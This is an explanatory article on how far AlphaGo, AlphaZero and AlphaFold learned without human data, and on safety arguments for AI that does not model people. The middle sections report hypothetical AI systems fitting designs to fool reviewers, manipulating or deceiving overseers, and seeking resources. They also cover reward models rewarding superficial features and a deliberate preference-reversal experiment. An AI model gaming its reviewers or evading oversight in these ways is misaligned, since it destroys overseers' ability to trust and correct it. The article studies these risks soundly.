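# Do scientific and mathematical AI systems since 2020 still learn without human data?

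## What does it mean for an AI system to learn without human data?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program acquires a skill by adjusting itself to examples or results, instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote out in full. The program is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. Most training uses human data, meaning anything that people wrote, chose, measured or judged. For example, a translation program trains on documents that people translated, and a program that reads X-rays trains on images that doctors labelled.

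In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go without studying any human games. Developers of later systems for science and mathematics described several of them in similar terms. How accurate that description is depends on what counts as human data. This section starts with the game programs because DeepMind built three in succession, each using less human input than the one before.

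### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so a computer cannot examine every possible sequence of moves. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) introduced AlphaGo, a program that began by learning to imitate human players. The researchers took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an online server, held back a million for testing, and trained a network on the rest to predict the human player's next move. The network predicted the move correctly in 57.0% of the test positions.

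The network then trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a reward, with no examples to copy. It played against earlier versions of itself, receiving +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This is self-play, in which a system produces its own opponents or problems. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only by imitation.

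Self-play also made up for a shortage of human games. AlphaGo needed another network to estimate who was winning, but when Silver and colleagues trained it on human games, it memorised the outcomes. They switched to 30 million self-play games, taking one position from each, and the memorising almost stopped. Training examples made by a program in this way are called synthetic data. The finished program still relied on human data, because its search worked better with moves suggested by the network trained to imitate humans than with moves from the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because humans consider a more varied set of promising moves. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

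AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games altogether. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave a network random parameters and let it play itself. In each position the network makes a first guess at the best moves, a list of probabilities **p**, and a forecast *v* of who will win. A search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then tries out many continuations, with the network as its guide, and returns a better list of probabilities, **π**. At the end of the game the rules give the result *z*, which is +1 or −1. Training changes the parameters θ so as to reduce

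*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**·log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

The first term grows when the forecast was wrong, and the second grows when the first guess differs from what the search found. The last term keeps the parameters small, which guards against memorising. The improved network makes the search stronger, which gives the network better targets, and the cycle repeats. Every quantity in the formula comes from the program's own play or from the rules of Go.

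For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on human games, using nearly the same formula but replacing **π** with the human expert's move. This network predicted human moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did and played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

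The comparison doesn't show whether starting from human games is a handicap, because the twin only imitated and never went on to self-play. AlphaGo Master provides a closer test, since it used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 after 40 days of training. But Master also kept some hand-designed board features, so its loss could be due to the human games, the features, or both.

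AlphaZero, the last of the three, applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that it played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. In the later, peer-reviewed paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

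### What the programs still received

The AlphaGo Zero paper lists what the developers supplied: the complete rules, a scoring method, input shaped as a 19-by-19 image, and the fact that a Go position means the same thing when rotated or reflected. The developers also took the network's design from image recognition.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, thought that AlphaGo Zero started with much more than the *tabula rasa*, or blank slate, of its paper's abstract. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) treats what any system can do as a function of its built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing a problem, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. AlphaGo Zero also had a tree search written by programmers and convolutional layers, a network design that recognises the same pattern anywhere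 on the board. The decision to exploit symmetry in Go but not in chess, where pawns move only forward, also used human knowledge about the two games.

Marcus adds that an earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games came closer to a blank slate, since it received only the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves. He infers that AlphaGo owed part of its strength to the extra structure. He bases this on the assumption that the Atari system would have failed at Go, which is plausible but he did not test it.

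The facts are largely undisputed, and the disagreement is mostly about how much "blank" should cover. In the peer-reviewed AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues use *tabula rasa* in a narrower sense, to mean learning without human knowledge or data specific to the domain, and they cite one algorithm's success at three games as evidence. Tree search fits this definition because it is as useful in shogi as in chess. The encoding of the board and moves does not quite fit, because people had to write a new one for each game. Either way, Marcus's objection applies to "without human knowledge", the phrase in the title of the AlphaGo Zero paper, but not to "without human data".

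### Seven kinds of human input

Board games suit self-play unusually well because a program can use the rules to determine the winner of millions of games with very little computation. Systems for science and mathematics need another way to judge results, often a verifier, which is a program that checks answers mechanically, such as a proof checker or a simulator. Many recent systems also start from a language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, whether that text is human writing or formal code. Developers usually begin with pretraining, a broad first stage of training on a large amount of human text, before they train the model for any particular task. AlphaGo was trained in the same order on a small scale, first on human examples and then by trial and error.

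People can therefore enter a system in more ways than a Go program would suggest. Seven are worth keeping apart:

1. Rules and goal: what the system may do and what counts as success. The rules of chess are an example.
2. Hand-built engines and representations: software that people wrote to do part of the work, or a format that they designed for the problem. Stockfish in 2017 judged positions by features such as king safety and pawn structure, which human experts had worked out.
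3. Chosen problems: questions that people selected or posed, without the answers. A set of competition problems is one.
4. Measurements of nature: results that people obtained with instruments, such as the positions of atoms in a protein.
5. Worked solutions: examples of people doing the task well, like the 160,000 games from which AlphaGo learned.
6. General text: books, web pages, computer code and correspondence, which people wrote for their own purposes.
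7. Judgement as feedback: people's ratings of what the system produces, for instance a choice between two answers.

Human data, in the strict sense, means the problems, measurements, solutions, text and judgements that a system trains on. Rules and hand-built software also shape a system, but they are not training examples. The distinction blurs in one case, when a hand-built engine generates synthetic data. Human expertise then reaches the training set indirectly, although no person wrote any of the examples.

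Each later section on a single system ends with a tally against this list. For AlphaZero at chess the tally is short.

| Kind of human input | What AlphaZero received at chess |
|---|---|
| Rules and goal | The complete rules, with −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win |
| Hand-built engines and representations | No chess engine; a general tree search, a convolutional network, and encodings of the board and the moves |
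| Chosen problems | None; self-play produced the positions |
| Measurements of nature | None |
| Worked solutions | None |
| General text | None |
| Judgement as feedback | None; the rules scored every game |

The table omits a few small items. Silver and colleagues list two in their 2017 account of AlphaZero. They used the typical length of a game to decide when to stop a long one and call it a draw, and the typical number of legal moves to set how much randomness to add to the search. They also reused most of the search settings from AlphaGo Zero. But AlphaZero did without some things Stockfish had, including a carefully tuned book of openings and a table of perfect play for positions with few pieces. DeepMind used human games only after training, when it picked the most popular openings from a database of them and started some of the test matches from those openings.

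So AlphaZero took a substantial amount from people, all of it in the first two rows, and no human data.

### Human data and a human model

We can know whether a system used human data without knowing whether it has a human model, meaning that it has learned something about how people think, behave or judge.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, trained on a table of known structures. Each entry gives a protein's chemical sequence and the positions of its atoms, which laboratory workers determined by experiment. People chose the proteins, ran the instruments and checked the results, so the table is human data by any reasonable definition. A network that trains on it learns how chains of amino acids fold. It learns almost nothing about the people who made the measurements, except perhaps a little about which proteins interested them.

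A network trained to predict the next word in a corpus of emails does better if it can anticipate what the sender wants, what the recipient already knows, which excuse is likely to work, and how someone writes when hiding a mistake. Predicting the text well therefore calls for a human model, even if nobody set out to build one. Both collections are human data, but they differ in what they are about, and the safety case for avoiding human models depends on that difference.

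An AI system can model humans to different degrees. The AlphaGo network trained to imitate human players had a very limited model of them. It could often predict a strong player's next move, but it had no information about people away from the board. AlphaGo Zero played better than a similar network trained on human games, although it was worse at predicting human moves.

An AI system can also come to resemble people without any human data. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero discovered and frequently played each of the twelve most popular human chess openings during self-play, probably because the same openings are good for anyone who plays by the same rules. It is much harder to imagine a system developing a full model of humans without human data, because it can only learn about people if its training includes some information about them.

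### Three claims that sound alike

"Without human data" excludes every problem, measurement, solution, text or judgement that came from people. "Without human demonstrations" excludes only worked solutions to the task. Such a system may still practise on problems that people posed, and may have read a library beforehand. "From scratch" is a claim about the starting point: training begins from random parameters and copies no human examples. (Engineers also use the phrase loosely, for any network that began with random parameters, even if it then copied human games by the million.)

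| System | Without human data? | Without human demonstrations? | From scratch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | No | No | No |
| AlphaZero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random parameters, then trial and error on problems that people wrote | No | Yes | Yes |
| Language model pretrained on human text, then trial and error on a new task | No | Only for the new task | No |

AlphaZero satisfies all three, which is probably one reason why people use them interchangeably. DeepMind's own announcements also moved between such phrases. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote about learning from scratch and called their program a significant step towards the field's long-standing ambition of superhuman performance "with no human input". That phrase is fair as an ambition but would be false as a description of AlphaGo Zero, because the rules of Go are human input.

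The phrases are most misleading for the pretrained language model in the last row. Its developers can truthfully say that they showed it no solutions to the new task, but its pretraining text may contain thousands of worked solutions to very similar problems.

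## Why would it matter for safety whether a scientific AI learned from people?

A developer might avoid human data because it is scarce, or because imitating people could limit a system to human ability. Some AI safety researchers have another reason. They think a very capable AI would be less dangerous if it had no model of people, because deceiving or manipulating people takes some understanding of them.

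Ramana Kumar, a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). MIRI is a nonprofit in California that studies the risks of advanced AI. Their paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people at most intellectual work. Human values are hard to write down as a precise goal, so most proposals for a safe AGI have the system learn them from what people say, do and approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more work on approaches that don't need this, although they did not consider their arguments decisive.

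What people want on reflection can differ from how they judge whether they are getting it. For example, they might approve a plan because it looks good after an hour's reading. A human model captures these judgments. They usually match what people want, but a system that pushes hard for approval may find the cases where they don't. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone makes it a target.

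### Audits

Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AGI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers aren't certain it is safe, so they run it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, on data about invented cities. They then try stranger cities to see whether it can handle unfamiliar cases. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting metrics and arguments, and the developers must decide whether to go ahead with the real city.

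It matters partly because a system that learns from people may form a model of those who review its work. Reviewers might approve a design because it is good or because it suits them. If the system has learned only about transport, for example, the second explanation is unlikely, so approval is fairly strong evidence of quality. If it has also learned about the reviewers, it may have fitted its designs to their judgement, and they can't easily detect this because they use the same judgement to check the designs.

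Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose one design in five is good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 designs, they approve 18 good and 8 bad, so an approved design is good 69% of the time. Now suppose the system has learned what reviewers like, and they approve 60% of its bad designs. They still approve 18 good designs but now approve 48 bad ones, so an approved design is good only 27% of the time.

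Kumar and Garrabrant express the point with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Human modelling raises the mutual information between a system's outputs and the reviewers' judgement, which makes the audit less independent. Taken literally, this is too broad, because an excellent transport engineer's designs would also share information with the judgement of competent reviewers. The concern is information shared for reasons other than quality.

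Even without a human model, development still favours designs that fool reviewers if reviewers reject a flawed design and developers then adjust the system until its designs pass. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure much weaker, because it acts only once per round of debugging, while a system with a human model can optimise for approval throughout its work. They compare the difference to that between learning a subject for an exam, which produces a score that reflects knowledge of the subject, and practising on past papers, which produces a score that reflects skill at passing and may reflect knowledge less the higher it gets.

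Recent work on reward models gives some support to the worry. A reward model is a network that learns from people's choices between two answers, and developers use its scores to train language models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models with people on pairs of answers that isolated one superficial feature at a time, such as length. On average, these features had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with human preferences, so the models had learned to reward things that people, if anything, slightly disliked. The transit example shows a different gap, because the reviewers there sincerely approve of a bad design. Together, these cases suggest that a system trained on a human model faces two gaps, one between the model and human approval and another between approval and what is good.

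The audit argument is strongest when people have to judge the result themselves, and much weaker when a program can check the answer, as a proof checker does in mathematics.

### Bugs, manipulation and threats

Kumar and Garrabrant next consider a case where researchers have worked out how to build a safe AGI but make a mistake in building it. The resulting system may differ slightly from the intended design, so the developers would want every system close to that design to be safe as well. A bug changes how a system's knowledge affects its behaviour, and the most harmful bugs are likely to be those that make the system act on knowledge of what people care about.

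Their toy example is a sign error. If a system built to solve puzzles pursues its goal without limit, the results could be terrible, but they would have little to do with human preferences. If a system is built to satisfy human preferences and someone writes a minus where a plus should be, it works towards what people least want.

Something like this had happened by the end of 2019, on a small and harmless scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained a language model to produce text that human raters liked. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the model aimed for the lowest ratings instead. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of a penalty that kept the model's writing close to ordinary language, so the text stayed fluent. The researchers had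 told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model learned to write nothing else. It could find this "maximally bad output", as they called it, only because the ratings contained information about what people found bad.

A learned preference can also reverse without a coding error. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports training a strong reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single domain, labelled so that the harmful answer counted as the better one. The model's preferences then reversed in seven other domains. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model the reward model was built from. The researchers chose the harmful data on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen by accident. But it shows that a small error in what a reward model learns about human preferences can spread well beyond the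 domain where it occurred.

A system without a human model would still be dangerous if it had the wrong goal. For instance, a drug-design program with a reversed toxicity score would search for poisons. Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that, whatever the chance of a catastrophe caused by bugs, the very worst outcomes are more likely if the system has a human model.

They describe two further ways this could happen, one of which is manipulation. A good psychological model of people helps a system predict their mistakes, find gaps in their security and hide what it is doing. They think only a small change in design would turn a system that models people accurately into one that manipulates them.

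The other reason is threats. If an AI system cares about human values, someone could gain influence over it by threatening to harm what people value. Threatening to interfere with a theorem prover's theorems gives an extortionist much less leverage. The drawback is that an AI that can't be threatened through human welfare also has no reason to protect it.

### Mind crime and unexpected agents

Two of Kumar and Garrabrant's arguments depend on a more speculative assumption, that a detailed enough model of a person might be something like a person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of computations that have moral standing, such as a simulation that can feel pain. Nobody knows which computations, if any, have moral standing. But a system that models people seems more likely to run such a computation than a system that models proteins, because a model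 of a person may reproduce whatever makes people matter morally.

The last argument is that a system trained to predict human preferences could contain an agent that plans towards goals of its own. People choose actions by thinking about the consequences, and one way to predict their choices is to run a process that does the same. Kumar and Garrabrant think that human modelling increases this risk, but only slightly.

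### What it would cost to leave people out

Kumar and Garrabrant also list four difficulties with their own proposal.

The first reason is usefulness. If developers had a system that could prove any theorem or build materials atom by atom, they would still have to work out how to use it to make the future better. Giving everyone access to such a system, with no human values in it, would not obviously lead to a future that people would want.

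Even a task that seems independent of people contains some information about them. A transit system serves human passengers, so it is hard to describe a transit task without describing them. Puzzles reflect the people who set them, particularly if they have been adapted to represent practical problems. AlphaZero avoided this almost completely because it generated its positions through self-play, but a system that trains on competition problems learns from questions that people found interesting.

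The third difficulty is specification, because people usually leave out something they care about when they write a goal explicitly. Many researchers would therefore like AI systems to work out what people mean from a vague request, which seems to require a model of humans. Finally, modelling people may be the best way to get good performance. Developers may want a system to reproduce some human ways of thinking, which may be difficult to separate from information about what humans want.

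Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should decide early whether to use human models, because a system should either use them very well or avoid them altogether. They also suggest changing what researchers build by default. They think an AI trained in a virtual world that a program generates is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Language models have since made this choice of training data the central practical issue.

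An earlier version of the idea appears in *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on Arbital, an online reference site about AI alignment. A "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user, and a behaviorist genie is one that its designers have prevented from modelling minds in any detail beyond an approved list. According to the entry, this would be demanding because designers would need a reliable way to tell whenever the system was modelling a human or anything that humans had partly affected. A commenter below the entry argues that developers would be very unlikely to accept such a large loss of performance for safety. The commenter also doubts that the restriction would help much, since an AI that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people probably has a deeper fault.

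### STEM AI

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then also at MIRI, turned the idea into a specific training plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, methods for examining what happens inside a network, to check that the model was not reasoning about anything outside its sandbox.

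Hubinger judged every proposal by four tests:

1. Outer alignment: if the model really did pursue the objective that developers trained it on, would they like the result?
2. Inner alignment: does the training actually produce a model that pursues this objective?
3. Training competitiveness: could a team that was ahead of its rivals afford to train the model this way without losing its lead?
4. Performance competitiveness: would the finished system do the things that people want advanced AI for?

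STEM AI probably fails the first test, because Hubinger expects that the best possible solver of STEM problems, with unlimited training, would have goals that put it in conflict with people. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a system can come to seek both without anyone intending it. He thinks STEM AI might still be safe in practice if the second test went well, which could be considerably easier if the system doesn't model people.

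Hubinger's main worry about inner alignment is that a sandboxed model that considers only STEM problems could still create other models, which might consider the outside world. As possible remedies, he suggests that developers could try to prevent the model from searching internally for ways to reach a goal, or allow such search only if it was myopic, meaning that it ignored the longer-term consequences of its answers. Either condition might be easier to enforce without human models, because modelling an agent makes a system more likely to become an agent itself.

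The third test was an open question in 2020. Machine learning had already made progress in proving theorems and predicting protein structures, but Hubinger did not know whether that progress would continue to keep pace with progress in areas such as language.

He gives a mixed verdict on the fourth test. Restricting a system to STEM could greatly limit its uses, but solving STEM problems alone might bring enormous economic benefits and cures for major diseases. He also thinks those benefits could give the developers a large enough advantage to invest heavily in making other kinds of AI safe.

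Hubinger's strongest objection is that STEM AI can't help with alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Many researchers hope that the first advanced AI will help make the second one safe. But aligning an AI with people involves thinking about people, and the proposal relies on the model never doing that. STEM AI was the only one of the eleven proposals with this limitation. The technology it produces could also make powerful AI easier to build without making it safer. Hubinger suggests pointing the system at technologies that might help indirectly, such as emulating a whole human brain, but he is unsure whether this would work.

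This objection is harder to avoid than the others because it follows from the purpose of the design. Better training methods could improve STEM AI's performance on the third test, but no improvement would let a system that knows nothing about humans study human values.

### Garrabrant and Shah

In February 2021 Garrabrant discussed the subject with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind who had been sceptical of the original post. Bensinger (2021) published an edited transcript that August as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*.

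Garrabrant's reasons had changed since 2019, and he now put most weight on oversight. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of effort, researchers might learn to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system that was thinking about people was trying to help them or manipulate them. If a system has no need to think about people, overseers can treat any sign that it is doing so as a warning. Shah agreed that telling help from manipulation was harder, but he was much more optimistic about oversight in general.

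Shah also objected to treating human modelling as something a system either does or doesn't do. He proposed a scale from 0 to 10 for how much a system models people, and argued that a system's position depends mainly on its task and less on the source of its feedback. He gave the example of iterated distillation and amplification, a method in which AI systems learn repeatedly from human experts who have AI helpers. He argued that developers could use it to build an excellent physics system that knew little about people, even though people had supplied the training signal.

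Garrabrant replied that the experts also supervise how the system reaches its answers, which gives it a lot of information about them. Shah agreed. Feedback on results can be nearly independent of the person giving it, because a calculation is right or wrong whoever checks it, but feedback on reasoning reflects how people think. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he admitted to making up. In a system for sales or marketing, it might add 1%, because the task itself already involves a lot of information about people.

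Garrabrant's case for pursuing the approach had three parts:

1. It may be possible to build an AGI that only solves problems in a field such as physics.
2. This may be safer than building one that models people.
3. Such a system may be enough to "save the world", by which he meant getting humanity past the danger from advanced AI.

He gave the second claim a moderate probability and the third a small but not negligible one. He argued that even the chance of all three being true was high enough to deserve a lot of attention, particularly since few people were working on it. Shah was somewhat more pessimistic about each part.

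Shah said that AI could almost certainly do superhuman scientific work without human models, and gave AlphaFold as an example. AlphaFold did use human data, so it supports only the claim about human models, and only in one domain. Shah said he would probably bet against training a system to reason well about science in general the same way. A system that couldn't learn reasoning from people would have to discover it through something like evolution, and he thought learning from people would usually be the best approach because it would be so much easier.

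Garrabrant thought that developers could partly avoid this drawback by building in what they already know about good decision-making. A Go program needs no model of people, and he suggested that methods similar to self-play might extend to mathematics or physics. Shah added that physics would require a simulated environment. Neither had a worked-out method.

Garrabrant acknowledged that a system that had discovered reasoning for itself might think in ways people couldn't follow. He considered this a different kind of risk from a system that understands people too well, and wanted researchers to study both because he couldn't tell which was worse. Shah thought the science-only approach was less risky for systems somewhat more capable than people, since a system that knows little about people would struggle to deceive them. The approach worried him more for systems far beyond human ability,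 which might want more resources, study the outside world to get them, and learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the approach forever.

Much of their disagreement came from how they judged the alternatives. Shah thought amplification was more than a hundred times as likely to work as the science-only plan. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, had already reported Shah's estimate of a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention, mainly because he expected progress to be gradual and researchers to fix problems as they appeared. Garrabrant didn't expect any plan to work, so an unlikely but neglected one appealed to him more. A reader asked below the transcript why companies would choose any of these methods over the cheapest and fastest one. Shah answered that he and Garrabrant both knew about those incentives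 and probably agreed on how strong they were.

### Two predictions

Shah's position contains two predictions that don't depend on anyone's views about catastrophe.

The first prediction is that in some scientific domains a system can outperform people without having a model of them. A system like AlphaFold supports this prediction if its training included nothing that would teach it about people. Training on problems, measurements and rules that people supplied doesn't count against the prediction, but training on a large body of human prose would.

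The second prediction is that general scientific reasoning will come from learning from people, because developers will find the alternative too difficult. The best evidence against this would be a system that started without human text and could reason well across many areas of mathematics or science, including on problems unlike those it had practised. Superhuman performance at another well-defined task would not count against the prediction.

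## What did AlphaFold learn from?

AlphaFold learned mainly from measured protein structures, billions of protein sequences, and its own predictions. Shah gave it as an example of a scientific system without a human model.

### The protein folding problem

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. There are twenty common kinds, so biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each link, or residue, in the chain. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. For example, Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* explains that myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, has a pocket for an iron-containing molecule that picks up and releases oxygen.

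Biologists can easily read a protein's amino-acid sequence, but finding its shape takes much more work. The conventional method is to grow a crystal of the protein and infer the positions of its atoms from how the crystal scatters X-rays. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that this takes months to years for a single protein. Laboratories had by then determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences. Researchers had been trying for more than 50 years to compute the shape from the sequence instead.

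AlphaFold's developers needed examples with known answers because they had no practical way to check a proposed fold. In principle, a physics simulation could score a program's proposed folds, as the rules of Go score its games, and the program could learn from the scores. But simulating even a moderate-sized protein takes too much computation, a protein's stability depends on its surroundings, and the available models of the physics aren't accurate enough.

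Since 1994 researchers have compared methods for predicting protein structure in a contest called CASP. As *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* explains, entrants predict structures from sequences while other groups determine the real structures by experiment, and independent assessors compare the two. Accuracy improved slowly until 2016, and the methods still could not predict difficult proteins accurately.

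### From letters to a shape

DeepMind won the 2018 contest with the first AlphaFold (Senior, 2020), which predicted the distances between pairs of residues and then adjusted a protein chain until it fitted them. For the 2020 contest the team built a new system, AlphaFold 2, in which one network predicts the positions of the atoms directly.

To predict a protein's structure, AlphaFold first uses standard bioinformatics software to search databases for proteins with similar amino acid sequences, mostly from other species. The software lines up the sequences in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, where each row is a protein and each column holds the same position in the chain. It also retrieves the known structures of a few related proteins, if there are any, as templates.

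The alignment helps because residues that touch tend to evolve together. Suppose that positions 12 and 47 are far apart in the chain but meet when it folds, and that they attract each other because one has a positive charge and the other a negative charge. A mutation that reversed one charge would push them apart, unless another mutation reversed its partner as well. An invented family might look like this:

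| Relative | Position 12 | Position 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Positive | Negative |
| Mouse | Positive | Negative |
| Trout | Negative | Positive |
| Yeast | Negative | Positive |

Four sequences are weak evidence that two positions touch, because the mouse and human versions may match only through common ancestry. Hundreds of varied sequences can give strong evidence, but if position 12 touches 47 and 47 touches 80, positions 12 and 80 may vary together without touching. During training, Jumper and colleagues hid or changed some of the letters in each alignment and required the network to restore them. This encouraged the network to learn the patterns itself, without a formula written by the researchers for separating these cases.

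The main part of the network, the Evoformer, works on two tables. One represents the alignment, and the other has an entry for every pair of residues. Information passes back and forth between them through 48 blocks. If residue A is close to B, and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. The developers built this fact into the design by having the network update each pair's entry using the other two sides of every triangle that contains it.

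The structure module then turns the tables into a shape. It starts with all the residues at the same point, facing the same way, and moves and rotates each one into place. It can break the chain temporarily, which lets it adjust all parts of the protein at once. The network then takes its own output as input and repeats the process. Jumper and colleagues extracted 192 intermediate structures, one for each block in each of four passes, and found that the shape usually improved smoothly. For an especially difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged the pieces for many blocks before settling on a structure.

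AlphaFold 2 also gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which predicts how well the surrounding structure will match an experiment. Jumper and colleagues tested the scores on 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data and found a correlation of 0.76 with measured accuracy. A biologist can therefore see which parts of a prediction are probably wrong.

In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. AlphaFold was also accurate on proteins without close relatives in its training set, with a median error of 1.46 Å on 3,144 later chains of this kind.

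### Structures, sequences and its own predictions

During training, the network predicts a structure and receives a penalty for differing from the known one. A blog post by seongokryu, *SSL for Co-Folding Part 2*, sets out the main penalty. Leaving aside a constant and writing predicted values with a prime, it is roughly

*L* = average over *i* and *j* of min(‖*T*′ᵢ⁻¹(*x*′ⱼ) − *T*ᵢ⁻¹(*x*ⱼ)‖, 10 Å).

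Here *x*ⱼ is the position of atom *j*, and *T*ᵢ is the position and orientation of residue *i*. The expression *T*ᵢ⁻¹(*x*ⱼ) is the position of atom *j* as seen from residue *i*. The penalty compares this position in the predicted and known structures for every residue and atom, and stops growing once the two differ by 10 Å. The known values of *T* and *x* come from outside, and for the experimental structures they are laboratory measurements, whereas every quantity in AlphaGo Zero's formula came from the rules or the program's own play.

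AlphaFold learned from experimentally determined protein structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the main public archive for such structures. Jumper and colleagues trained it on structures released up to 30 April 2018. They sampled less often from large groups of similar proteins so that heavily studied proteins would not dominate.

The alignments came from much larger collections of sequences without structures. The team assembled one of these, the Big Fantastic Database, from earlier collections. It holds about 2.2 billion protein sequences in 66 million families. Many of the sequences come from genetic material that researchers extracted directly from soil, seawater and other environments.

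The remaining training data was synthetic. Jumper and colleagues first trained a network on the PDB and used it to predict structures for 355,993 sequences. They then trained a new network of the same design from random parameters, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB. Training a network on the output of an earlier version is called self-distillation.

A network could improve by learning from another network's predictions partly because it had to reach the same answer from less evidence. The earlier network received the full alignments, while the new one received cropped proteins and smaller samples of the alignments. The training also ignored residues whose predicted positions looked unreliable. According to seongokryu, the team compared the predicted distances around each residue with those for 1,000 random sequences and excluded the residue if its distances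 were hardly more specific.

Jumper and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered (a procedure known as ablation). They tested the resulting versions on the 87 protein domains from the 2020 contest and on 2,261 recent chains without good templates. They report that the network reached high accuracy on PDB data alone, but that self-distillation "considerably improves" accuracy. seongokryu describes self-distillation as one of the most influential components in the study.

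Self-distillation resembles AlphaGo's use of self-play to make up for a shortage of human games. The rules of Go determined the correct result of every self-play game, but nobody had measured the structures of the 355,993 proteins used in self-distillation. Their predicted structures could extend what the network had learned from the PDB to new sequences, but could not be used to identify where the PDB-trained network was wrong.

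### What the data contain about people

Even at three months per protein, 100,000 structures in the PDB would represent 25,000 years of labour. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, credits AlphaFold's success partly to the decades of experiments behind these structures and partly to statistical methods that biologists had developed gradually. Other laboratories had sequenced the proteins in the alignments, and others held back new structures so that CASP could run a blind test.

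AlphaFold learns very little about the people who produced its data. It receives amino acid sequences, alignments, templates and atomic positions, without the papers, laboratory notes or arguments that accompanied them. An accurate measurement of a protein would be equally useful whether a student, a technician or a robot had made it.

AlphaFold 2's training data does carry some traces of human choices. The model predicts the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), which depends on how laboratories prepare their samples. For example, certain proteins fold only around a haem group, the iron-containing molecule found in myoglobin. AlphaFold 2 can predict their folded shapes even though its input doesn't include haem, because it learned from samples that contained it. The PDB also contains more of the proteins that scientists found interesting or could crystallise. A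 network could learn something about the habits of structural biologists from these patterns, but nothing about what they believe or how to persuade them.

The audit problem that Kumar and Garrabrant described is also much smaller for AlphaFold. The CASP judges compare each prediction with an experimental result, so looking convincing does not raise a wrong structure's score. This check addresses only one kind of risk, and a person could still misuse a protein model to design something harmful.

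### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 2 predicted only the structures of proteins, but proteins work by binding to other molecules. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a system that predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and ligands, which are small molecules, including drugs, that bind to proteins. AlphaFold 3 trained on structures released up to 30 September 2021.

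AlphaFold 3 relies less on alignments than AlphaFold 2, processing them in four blocks and then using only the table of pairs. It also replaces the structure module with diffusion, a method used in image generators. During training, the developers add random noise to the atomic positions of a known structure, and the network learns to recover the original. Removing a little noise teaches it local chemistry, and removing a lot teaches it overall shape. To predict a structure, the network starts with random positions and removes the noise step by step.

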